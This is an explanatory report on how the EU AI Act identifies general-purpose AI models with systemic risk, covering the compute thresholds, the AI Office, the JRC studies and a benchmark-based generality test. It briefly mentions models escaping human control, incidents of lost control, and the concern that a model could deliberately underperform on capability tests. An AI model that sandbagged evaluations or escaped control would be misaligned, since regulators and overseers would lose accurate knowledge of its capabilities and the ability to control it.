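# Measuring the Capabilities and Reach of General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act

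## What the AI Act asks the EU to measure, and who does it

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of it covers AI systems, which are finished products such as a program that ranks job applicants, and it sets stricter rules for riskier uses. During the negotiations, the Council, where the member states' governments sit, and the European Parliament added a chapter on the large models that such products are built on. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date, gives OpenAI's GPTs, Google's Gemini and Mistral's models as examples.

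Chapter V has two tiers. Every provider of a general-purpose AI model has some documentation duties. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" have heavier duties, so someone has to identify those models. A regulator can judge a product's risk by its use. Ranking job applicants, for example, is riskier than filtering spam. A model that will end up in thousands of products has no single use to judge, so the EU has to rely mostly on measuring how capable the model is and how widely people use it.

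### The definitions

*Article 3*, a page of the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines the key terms. A *general-purpose AI model* has "significant generality", is capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into many different products. The definition doesn't specify how many tasks make a wide range or how well a model must perform them. It applies however the provider releases the model, but excludes models still in research or prototyping before they reach the market. The *provider* is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market, whether for money or for free.

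*High-impact capabilities* are those that match or exceed the ones "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The threshold rises when a stronger model comes out, so a model that would have met it in 2024 might well fall short in 2026. The definition doesn't specify how many models count as "the most advanced", or how close a score must be to count as a match.

The word "recorded" implies that somebody has tested these models and written down the results. Testers usually use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare one model with another. In HumanEval, a typical benchmark, the model writes short programs, and its score is the share of them that work. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) includes HumanEval among the benchmarks it suggests for the EU's purpose.

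To count as a *systemic risk* under the AI Act, a risk must be tied specifically to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies that build on a model. The impact can come from the model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives examples of possible risks, such as a model lowering the barriers to making chemical or biological weapons, escaping human control, or spreading discrimination and disinformation on a large scale.

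Read strictly, this definition is unlikely to cover a mediocre model with a hundred million users, because the risk has to be specific to high-impact capabilities and such a model has none. The Commission takes a wider view. In the same questions and answers, it says that some models below the state of the art may also pose systemic risk, for example through their reach or through "scaffolding", the software that lets a model use tools and work in many steps. Recital 110 of the Act supports this view, stating that systemic risks "increase with model capabilities and model reach". Recitals form the explanatory preamble to an EU law and guide how courts read its articles, but they create no duties by themselves.

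### Two routes to the higher tier

Article 51(1) sets out two ways for a model to become a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Holistic AI, a compliance firm, reproduces the wording in *Article 51*, which it has checked against the official text.

Under point (a), a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, evaluated with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". The lawmakers did not name the tools, but they included a presumption that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

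Under point (b), the Commission can decide that a particular model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those in point (a). It can do so on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. The wording is loose, because point (a) mentions capabilities but no impact. *Recital 111* more or less clarifies it by stating that a model should count if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". The number of users can therefore matter in a Commission decision under point (b), while point (a) covers only capabilities.

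For such a decision the Commission has to take account of seven criteria, which are in Holistic AI's *Annex XIII*. In plain words they are:

- the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the amount of computation that went into training, or a stand-in for it such as the estimated cost, time or energy;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state of the art for each kind;
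- benchmarks and other evaluations of capability, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it adapts to new ones, how autonomously it works, how far it scales and which tools it has;
- whether it has a high impact on the EU's internal market through its reach, which the law presumes at 10,000 registered business users in the EU;
- the number of registered end-users.

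The annex sets no weights for its criteria, and its only figure is the threshold of 10,000 businesses. The number of end-users is also a criterion, but it has no threshold. This gives the European Commission considerable freedom. A model of modest size could still qualify because of what it does on its own. In its published answers on AI agents, the Commission has said that a model's level of autonomy or its use of tools "can be decisive".

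According to Recital 111, the tools and thresholds the EU picks should also be "strong predictors of generality, its capabilities and associated systemic risk". It is hard for one instrument to predict all of these. A mathematics benchmark, for example, could predict a model's skill at mathematics very well but be almost useless for predicting whether the model would help someone make a weapon.

### What changes for the provider

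All providers of general-purpose models have to draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, as the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* sets out. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), a law firm's one-page table, adds documentation for the companies that build on the model. A provider of a model with systemic risk must do all this and also:

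- notify the Commission;
- evaluate the model, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks that the model may pose at EU level;
- track, document and report serious incidents;
- give the model adequate cybersecurity protection.

The Act therefore requires measurement at two points, when the EU decides whether a model belongs in the higher tier and when the provider tests it for risks. Under RGPD's *Article 55*, providers must evaluate "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". No such official standards exist yet, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not asked the European standards bodies to write any for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's timeline. Until they exist, providers can rely on a code of practice to show that they comply,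 according to the copy of the chapter in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. A provider that does not follow the code must show the Commission another adequate means of complying.

### The AI Office and the scientific panel

The European AI Office is in charge. It is part of the Commission's department for digital policy, not an independent agency, and under Article 3 any mention of the AI Office in the Act means the Commission. Springlex's *Article 88* gives the Commission "exclusive powers" to supervise and enforce Chapter V, and the Commission entrusts this work to the AI Office. National authorities can ask the Commission to use those powers, but they do not enforce the rules on general-purpose models themselves.

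The AI Office predates the Act, and its first task in the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) is "developing tools, methodologies and benchmarks for evaluating capabilities" of general-purpose models, especially the very large ones that pose systemic risks. That wording doesn't mention reach, but the Commission's web page *European AI Office* describes the same task as evaluating "capabilities and reach" and also "classifying models with systemic risks". A web page cannot create a legal duty. Under either wording, though, the Office needs some way to count users, because the Commission has to apply Annex XIII and two of its seven criteria concern them.

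The same page lists more than 125 staff in six units. Many of them do other work, such as promoting AI in robotics, health and business. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in late July that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 people. That is a small group when several companies release new models every few months, and it helps explain why the Office relies on outside scientists.

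One source of such help is the scientific panel of independent experts, whose 60 members the Commission appointed on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) reports that the panel helps develop evaluation tools and benchmarks and advises on which models to classify as posing systemic risk. Its strongest power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office, backed by a simple majority of members, that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions in Article 51. The Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model, and designate it as posing systemic risk. With the backing of a third of its members, the panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider, though the AI Office may refuse.

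The European Commission called a special meeting of the panel on 9 October 2026 to discuss incidents in which people lost control of models, and technical developments in how far people can monitor models and in self-improving models.

### The Joint Research Centre and its six studies

The other source of help is the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, which has no powers over providers. It had advised on the AI Act since 2020, and after the Council and Parliament reached political agreement in December 2023, it began an internal study of the technical terms in Chapter V with two outside experts. According to the editors' note in Hobbhahn and colleagues, the resulting 2024 report offered preliminary views on computation, generality, capabilities and systemic risk, and one of its clear conclusions was that these questions needed more scientific work.

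The Joint Research Centre (JRC) therefore set up a pool of 15 outside experts, which worked closely with the AI Office from September 2024 to June 2025. The pool produced six studies, which the JRC announced on 14 October 2025.

Six studies together cover most of what Chapter V leaves open. *Training Compute Thresholds*, part of the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, covers how to estimate and check the amount of computation used to train a model. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, address which models count as general-purpose, and a companion study addresses when a modified model has changed enough to count as a new one. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose a way to combine several benchmark scores into one measure of capability. A fifth study reviews safety benchmarks and their use in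 evaluating systemic risk. The sixth, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, defines reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model. It adopts the wider view of systemic risk and considers harms such as bias, which matter once a model is widely used, whether or not it is at the technological frontier.

None of this binds the Commission. The reports are external studies, and the editors ask readers to take them as "the opinion of the authors" and not as the position of the Commission or of the editors themselves. The editors add that many of the problems still lack a widely accepted solution. A research report also cannot change a threshold in Article 51 or designate a model, because only a formal act of the Commission can do so. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave it to the enforcement authority to choose the existing model that would mark the borderline,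 and they treat whether their method is a suitable tool under Article 51 as outside their scope.

Still, Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model developers see EU rules become clearer with scientific studies*, judged that the studies could shape enforcement. That seems right, because they are the most detailed public account of how the EU might do the measuring. The experts also gave input to the Commission's 2025 guidelines on which providers have duties under the chapter. Marius Hobbhahn, José Hernández-Orallo and Lorenzo Pacchiardi, who helped write the studies, now sit on the scientific panel, where they can advise the AI Office on the questions they wrote about.

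### The dates, and the 2026 amendment

The duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers, including fines, began only on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office began by sending providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

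The EU amended the Act just before those powers began. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, dates from 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. It is best known for postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but it did not postpone any rules for general-purpose models.

In Chapter V, the amendment changes only Article 56(6), on codes of practice. The Commission can no longer approve a code through a formal implementing act; it assesses whether the code is adequate and publishes the assessment. The two routes in Article 51, the duties in Article 55 and the seven criteria in Annex XIII have not changed since 2024.

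The AI Office gained new powers over AI systems. With some exceptions, it is now the only supervisor of systems built by the underlying model's developer or by a company in the same corporate group, such as a developer's chatbot based on its own model. The Office also supervises AI systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. For these systems, it can inspect business premises, make a company's promises legally binding and impose fines. The new Article 64(3) also requires that the Office receive "adequate resources" to enforce the Act, "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", which leaves the amount to the annual budget negotiations.

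## Training compute as the first screen

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. Training compute is the only measure for which Article 51 sets a numerical threshold, 10^25 FLOP.

The main advantage of training compute is that a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas benchmarks require a model that already exists. The developer knows roughly how much computing a run will need because it has to reserve thousands of chips for weeks or months. The lawmakers gave this reason in Recital 112, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accordingly ask providers to estimate the total before the large run begins.

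The other reason is that compute has tracked capability. *Training Compute Thresholds*, the JRC study (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), reproduces a comparison of 231 language models in which those trained with more compute tended to predict the next word better. Compute also helps to predict a model's average score over many tasks, but it does not reliably predict the score on any one of them, so a regulator can't tell from a FLOP count whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

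That limits how the number can be used. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, an earlier paper with the same main title as the JRC study, Heim and Koessler (2024) argued that compute was the most suitable metric for identifying models that deserve further scrutiny. Their claim covers its use as a first filter, not as a final verdict. Heim also co-wrote the JRC study, so the two works are not independent.

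### The formula and two worked examples

For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. Training a model on one token takes about six operations per parameter. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction, using each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. In the backward pass, the training program works out how to change the parameters to improve the prediction. It calculates a correction for each parameter and an error signal for the previous layer of the model. Each of these two calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds about four operations per parameter.

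Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is nearly four times the threshold. The formula leaves out some work that grows with the length of the text the model reads at once, so Erben and colleagues compared its result with a more detailed calculation for the same model. The detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. The difference was small because only about 5% of the training used very long texts.

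DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, needs one adjustment. It is a "mixture-of-experts" model, which means that only some of its parameters work on any given token. Parameters that sit idle cost no operations, so the formula should include only the active ones. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion of those and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

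DeepSeek's training compute is about a third of the threshold. The two models were trained on almost the same amount of text, so nearly all of the elevenfold gap in compute comes from the number of active parameters. A model trained on DeepSeek's 14.8 trillion tokens would need about 113 billion active parameters to reach 10^25 FLOP.

A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their maximum speed and the share of that speed they achieved, which is typically between 20% and 60% for language models. In one example from the Commission's guidelines, an unnamed language model took 370,000 chip-hours to train on Nvidia H100s, each with a maximum speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At 50% utilisation, this comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

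By the same arithmetic, the 16,384 H100s Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B would pass the 10^25 threshold in about 18 days at 40% utilisation. xAI's cluster in Memphis had 100,000 H100s by July 2024 and could have passed it in about three days at the same utilisation.

### The two figures in use

The Act itself sets the 10^25 threshold, and a provider may try to rebut the presumption of high-impact capabilities that comes with it. The provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once the model meets the threshold or once it becomes known that it will. The notification must give the compute estimate to two significant figures and explain how the provider calculated it. A provider that expects to stay below the threshold should keep tracking its total, including after release. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of the main training run as part of the same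 model's lifecycle, so later updates add to the total.

The second figure, 10^23 FLOP, is a hundred times lower and appears only in the Commission's guidelines. Under their "indicative criterion", a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more compute than this and it can generate text, speech, images from text or video from text. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

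The lower figure comes from Recital 98, under which models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general-purpose. The European Commission converted this into compute using eight unnamed models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters, which took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The consultation draft had proposed 10^22 FLOP, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final texts by the law firm Orrick. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that several of its earlier examples, which universities and non-profits had trained purely for research, were unrepresentative.

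The criterion does not apply where it clearly misclassifies a model. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, while an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can be. The criterion still covers many models. When the guidelines came out, the news site The Stack reported that researchers had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be.

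### What a provider has to count

Under Recital 111, training compute includes the computation for any step meant to make the model more capable before its release. The recital gives pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data as examples. Pre-training is the long first phase, in which a language model learns to predict text from a huge collection. Fine-tuning is shorter, later training on more selective material. Synthetic data is training material written by another model.

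The Commission therefore sets a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer has a model write 100 sample answers and keeps the best ten for training, it must count the compute used to write all 100, because it needed them to find the ten. If the synthetic data is publicly available, however, the compute used to generate it does not count, since developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. Compute used for testing doesn't count either, nor does compute used for experiments that only taught the researchers something.

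Erben and colleagues proposed a narrower rule for the same task, counting only computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the model's current state. They apply the rule to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that learned from games against itself. Searching for each good move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, and learning from the move took about 10^11. The search counts because the moves were useful mainly to the version of the program that was learning at the time. Ordinary synthetic data does not count under their rule, because any other model could use it too, though they concede that Recital 111 supports counting it.

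| Computation | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Writing private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Does not count if other models could reuse the data |
| Training a larger "teacher" model | Does not count | Does not count |
| Building on several existing models | Training of all the combined parameters counts | Often only the largest model's training counts |
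| Failed experiments | Do not count | Do not count |
| Accuracy | Any method, within 30% of the reported figure | An average of two methods |

The difference over synthetic data matters most, because a developer that generates its training data privately would report a higher compute total under the Commission's rule than under the experts' rule.

The 30% margin is generous for models near the threshold. A provider could report 8 × 10^24 in good faith for a model whose true total was 1.04 × 10^25, and the model would avoid the presumption. For models several times above or below the threshold, the margin makes no difference. All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision, so a developer can't reduce its total by using less precise arithmetic. A company that modifies someone else's model faces a separate test, based on one-third of the original training compute, according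 to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

### What the JRC's experts recommend

Erben and colleagues want the threshold to be used only to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They advise against using it to track a fixed level of capability, because better training methods keep lowering the compute needed to reach any given level. They therefore recommend raising it to 10^26 FLOP, arguing that the current figure would catch too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that the regulator has limited staff to examine them.

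They considered three ways to keep the figure up to date:

- The threshold could follow the frontier automatically, for example by staying ten times below the largest known training run. This would need no new decisions, but developers could not plan around it, and leading companies could influence it by choosing what to disclose.
- The regulator could review it at fixed intervals. This is more predictable, though a developer could time its training runs around the reviews, and six months is a long time in AI.
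- A permanent expert body could assess it continuously. This is the most flexible option, but it costs more and creates more uncertainty for companies.

The study's summary suggests reviews twice a year, while the main text leans towards continuous assessment, so the proposal is probably for a standing team that also reports on a schedule. The study is also inconsistent about how to average the two estimates of a model's compute. The main text calls for the geometric mean and the annex for the harmonic mean. The choice makes little difference when the estimates are close, but a legal rule would have to specify which mean to use.

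Two estimates are meant to make false reporting harder. Among 23 models for which both were possible, the hardware method and the formula differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. A gap of more than ten times would be evidence that a provider had not complied. But honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so a provider could misstate its figures slightly without being caught, or submit two false figures that agree. The regulator could check the figures against electricity use or ask cloud companies, which know how many chips a customer rented and for how long. However, about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would often need foreign cooperation. Erben and colleagues also suggest protecting whistleblowers and investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute.

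One proposal would let providers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of total training compute, unless the regulator asks for it. The 20% threshold was chosen because it is about as large as the measurement error. It makes sense for accounting but is risky as a guide to capability, because some of the training steps that use the least compute have large effects on what a model can do.

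The study's advice could quickly become outdated. Its four authors write that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier, and that much of their guidance rests on limited data and informal conversations with employees of AI companies. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, which is too wide to be much help to a regulator planning its staffing.

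### Where compute and capability come apart

A FLOP count measures the compute used to train a model, and developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute, most obviously through better algorithms and data. Erben and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3 as a recent model that achieves a given level of capability with less compute, and by the calculation above it is well under the threshold. As methods improve, increasingly capable models will fall below a fixed threshold. Lowering the threshold would capture them, but it would also capture many old models that used a lot of compute inefficiently, so no single threshold solves both problems.

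Distillation widens the gap. A developer trains a large "teacher" model and uses its outputs to train a smaller one, which gains much of the teacher's skill with a fraction of the compute. The Commission counts the compute used to generate private training data, but not the compute used to train the teacher. Generating data takes less compute than training, about two operations per parameter for each token. A hypothetical teacher with a trillion active parameters could generate a trillion tokens using 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. In a much smaller example from the JRC study, a model with 1.3 billion parameters went from 45% to 68% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, after fine-tuning on good synthetic data. The fine-tuning added about 2% to its training compute.

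Training after the initial phase, called pre-training, used to take little compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues estimate that one round of fine-tuning on example answers took about 1% of the compute of pre-training. Developers of newer reasoning models also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training program rewards the attempts that succeed. DeepSeek-R1 used roughly 20% of its compute after pre-training, and its reasoning improved far more than that share would suggest. The Commission's rules count this later training, but the two legal thresholds are a hundredfold apart, so a fifth more compute hardly changes where a model falls between them, even though the model itself may have changed a great deal.

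The training compute count excludes compute used when people run the model. A model such as OpenAI's o1 can work through a problem at length before it answers, and a user can run a model many times and keep the best result. Both methods use more compute to make the same model more capable, but its training total stays the same. Erben and colleagues consider this outside the scope of a threshold for developers, because the companies using a model often decide how much compute to use. That is a reasonable division of responsibility, but the count is therefore least informative about long-running agents, whose performance depends heavily on compute used after release.

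The researcher Sara Hooker went further in 2024, arguing that smaller models often outperform larger ones and that nobody had given a clear scientific justification for the Act's threshold of 10^25 or for the 10^26 in a US executive order. Erben and colleagues accept much of this. Their main reply is that the Commission can still designate a model below the threshold under Article 51(1)(b). This is a good answer to the charge that the threshold misses capable models, but only if the Commission learns about them. It would need evidence from other instruments that a small model was unusually capable, and no automatic notification would prompt it to look.

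Training compute is therefore more useful for picking out models to examine than for ruling them out. A very high total is a good reason to examine a model, since few companies spend that much to produce something mediocre. A low total used to be fairly good evidence that a model had limited capabilities, but it is much weaker evidence now.

### How many models are above the line

The most detailed public count comes from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models. Epoch lists 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that are probably below that level, though it cannot rule out that they reach it. It counts a model and its later variants as one. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so the number today is certainly higher.

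Many developers do not publish the inputs to the formula, so most of these figures are rough. Only nine of the 33 have what Epoch calls a high-precision estimate, and ten are speculative, including those for o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For some of the others, Epoch worked backwards from benchmark scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it knew, the result was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24 and the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25, which would have wrongly put the model above the 10^25 threshold. The AI Office is better placed to estimate compute because it can ask providers for the inputs.

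The known totals also vary widely. Epoch puts Inflection-2 at exactly 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, GPT-4 at about 2.1 × 10^25 and xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26. The same presumption applies to GPT-4 and Grok-3, although Grok-3 took about 22 times as much compute.

The number of models above the threshold is growing fast. In April, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the following months and that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold. A review was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). A higher threshold would also soon cover many models. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at over 10^26. Extrapolating from the trend, Epoch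 AI expected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. If that is right, the 10^26 threshold that the JRC's experts recommended in 2025 would cover more than the 10 to 20 models they wanted by the start of 2027.

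## Testing whether a model is general-purpose or has become a new model

A model must be a general-purpose AI model before it can be classified as one with systemic risk. For now, the European Commission decides whether a model is general-purpose mostly by using a compute indicator of 10^23 FLOP. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from late July, still gives this figure as current. In its guidelines, the Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for generality. It chose compute because it thought a precise list of required capabilities was not feasible, and because even a small developer can work out a FLOP count.

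The guidelines give examples of exceptions to the indicator but no test for recognising them. A footnote leaves open the use of benchmarks in future.

Burden and colleagues designed such a test for the JRC. It is a proposal, and the Commission has not adopted it.

### Turning the definition into something measurable

The definition in Article 3(63) has four parts. Burden and colleagues measure two of them, significant generality and competent performance of a wide range of distinct tasks. They assume that a model with both can also be built into many products, which is the third part. This assumption could fail, for instance if a developer used cryptography to lock a very capable model to one kind of robot. The fourth part, the exclusion of models still in research, is a purely legal matter.

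They then had to decide which abilities to test, how to test them, how good is good enough, and how many abilities a model needs. For the first decision they drew on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used account of human intelligence with ten broad abilities. Other researchers had already expanded it into 14 abilities relevant to AI. To keep testing manageable, Burden and colleagues cut the 14 to four domains:

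- attention and search, which means focusing on the relevant part of a stream of information and finding items that meet given criteria;
- comprehension and compositional expression, which means understanding language or other meaningful material and expressing ideas;
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, which means generalising from examples and learning from instructions or demonstrations;
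- quantitative and logical reasoning, which means working with numbers and rules to reach new conclusions.

They call these a minimum set and accept that someone else could defend a different one. Leaving out physical movement is easy to justify, since a chatbot doesn't need a body. Leaving out planning and sequential decision-making is harder to justify. It may have been fine for the chatbots of 2024, but many models now work as agents that have to plan and carry out long tasks.

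### How ADeLe rates a question

Burden and colleagues reject averaging benchmark scores as a way to test the four domains, because benchmarks differ in difficulty and in how often a random guess is right. Many benchmarks also test several abilities at once. For example, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) found in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that a set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also demanded considerable ability in most other areas.

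Their alternative, Annotated Demand Levels (ADeLe), rates each question separately on 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover other sources of difficulty, namely how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. Each scale runs from 0, where the question doesn't need the ability, to "5+". Written instructions describe each level and give three sample questions for it.

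In one well-known puzzle, Anne moves Sally's marble without Sally knowing, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. This question might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. A separate figure measures how hard the answer is to guess, and it is 75% for a question with four options.

Zhou and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales, because rating them by hand would cost too much. As a check, five people rated a sample and agreed on a joint rating for each question. The correlation between their ratings and GPT-4o's was at least 0.75 on every scale and averaged 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

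Burden and his three co-authors on the JRC study also co-wrote the ADeLe paper, so their recommendation of the method is not independent.

### From answers to an ability score

Once the questions have ratings, measuring a model on one scale takes four steps:

1. The model answers all the questions.
2. The testers sort the questions by their level on that scale and discard any that are more demanding on another scale. Otherwise a model might fail an easy logic question because it also required advanced chemistry.
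3. They calculate the share of correct answers at each level.
4. They fit an S-shaped curve to those shares and find the level at which the model has a 50% chance of success. That level is its ability.

The curve has this form, where *k* sets how steeply success falls as questions get harder:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(*k* × (demand − ability)))

A hypothetical model answers 82% of the attention-and-search questions correctly at level 3, 62% at level 4 and 38% at level 5. Its success rate curve falls to 50% halfway between levels 4 and 5, so its ability is 4.5.

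This score depends much less on the mix of questions than an average does. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, answered 62% of the questions on the natural science scale correctly and had an ability of 4.3. If the testers repeated the 699 hardest questions 500 times each, its average would drop below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each level would be the same.

### From four scores to a yes or no

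Suppose the same invented model scores 4.5 in attention and search, 5.0 in comprehension and expression, 4.5 in conceptualisation and 2.5 in reasoning, and the regulator's cut-off is 4.0. Burden and colleagues consider three kinds of average. The arithmetic mean is 4.13, so the model counts as general-purpose. The geometric mean (the fourth root of the four scores multiplied together) is 3.99, and the harmonic mean, which a low score reduces most, is 3.83, so the model falls below the cut-off on both.

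A regulator could also count the domains a model passes instead of averaging its scores. This model would qualify if the rule required passes in three of the four domains, but not if it required all four.

For the 15 real models in the study, the choice of average hardly matters, because most of them are about equally good in all the domains. Burden and colleagues therefore consider the arithmetic mean a reasonable choice, as it is the simplest. The cut-off matters much more, as some of their results show:

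| Model | Arithmetic mean | Cut-off of 3.5 | Cut-off of 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | Passes | Passes |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 4.13 | Passes | Passes |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | Passes | Fails |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 | Passes | Fails |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3.68 | Passes | Fails |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | Fails | Fails |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.61 | Fails | Fails |

Burden and colleagues leave the official cut-off to the authorities, but they write favourably about 4.0. They think it picks out the models that experts would intuitively call general-purpose, and they give GPT-4o as an example, although GPT-4o does not meet that cut-off by their own figures.

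With a cut-off of 4.0, a distilled model with 14 billion parameters would count as general-purpose but Llama 3.1 405B wouldn't, although the Act presumes that Llama has high-impact capabilities. This is probably because the four domains leave out knowledge. Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge scores depend mostly on a model's size, whereas training a model to reason step by step raises its reasoning scores even when the model is small.

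A lower cut-off would include both large models but would still be stricter than the billion-parameter mark in Recital 98, since Llama 3.2 1B is about that size and scores 1.61. Burden and colleagues tried cut-offs between 3 and 4 to limit the number of models that would qualify. That is a policy aim and has little to do with what "general-purpose" means.

### What "competently" means

An ability of 4.0 is not enough by itself to judge whether a model is competent. Burden and colleagues would like to tie the levels to human performance, so that one person in ten could solve a level 1 question and one in 1,000 could solve a level 3 question. A few dozen answers per question would be enough to check the lower levels. Confirming that only one person in 100,000 can solve a question would take about 100,000 people, so the researchers suggest extrapolating from easier questions or recruiting specialists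 for the hardest ones.

The scale also depends on who takes the test. A group of scientists would produce a very different scale from a cross-section of the public, and the study doesn't specify which group to use. The scores in the table above use the original ADeLe levels, without any human calibration.

The result also depends on which tools the model can use. A calculator or a web search can turn failure into success, so Burden and colleagues want testers to fix the tools in advance and give every model the same ones. They leave the choice of tools to policymakers. Because a provider may well prefer its model to fail the test, they also want controlled conditions that make it hard for a model to underperform on purpose.

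### How well ADeLe predicts performance

If the ability scores measure real abilities, they should help predict how a model will do on questions it hasn't seen. For each of the 15 AI models, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict, from the question ratings alone, which questions the AI model would get right. They measured how well this worked with AUROC, the chance that the predictor rates a randomly chosen question the AI model got right as more likely to succeed than one it got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1.

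In an average weighted towards stronger models, the predictor scored 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on unfamiliar tasks and 0.75 on unfamiliar benchmarks. A Llama model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks but fell to 0.69 on unfamiliar benchmarks. The ratings therefore carry over to new material better than the alternative, which is what a regulator would want from a test of generality. They carry over less well for reasoning models, and the predictor scored only 0.71 for o1 on unfamiliar benchmarks.

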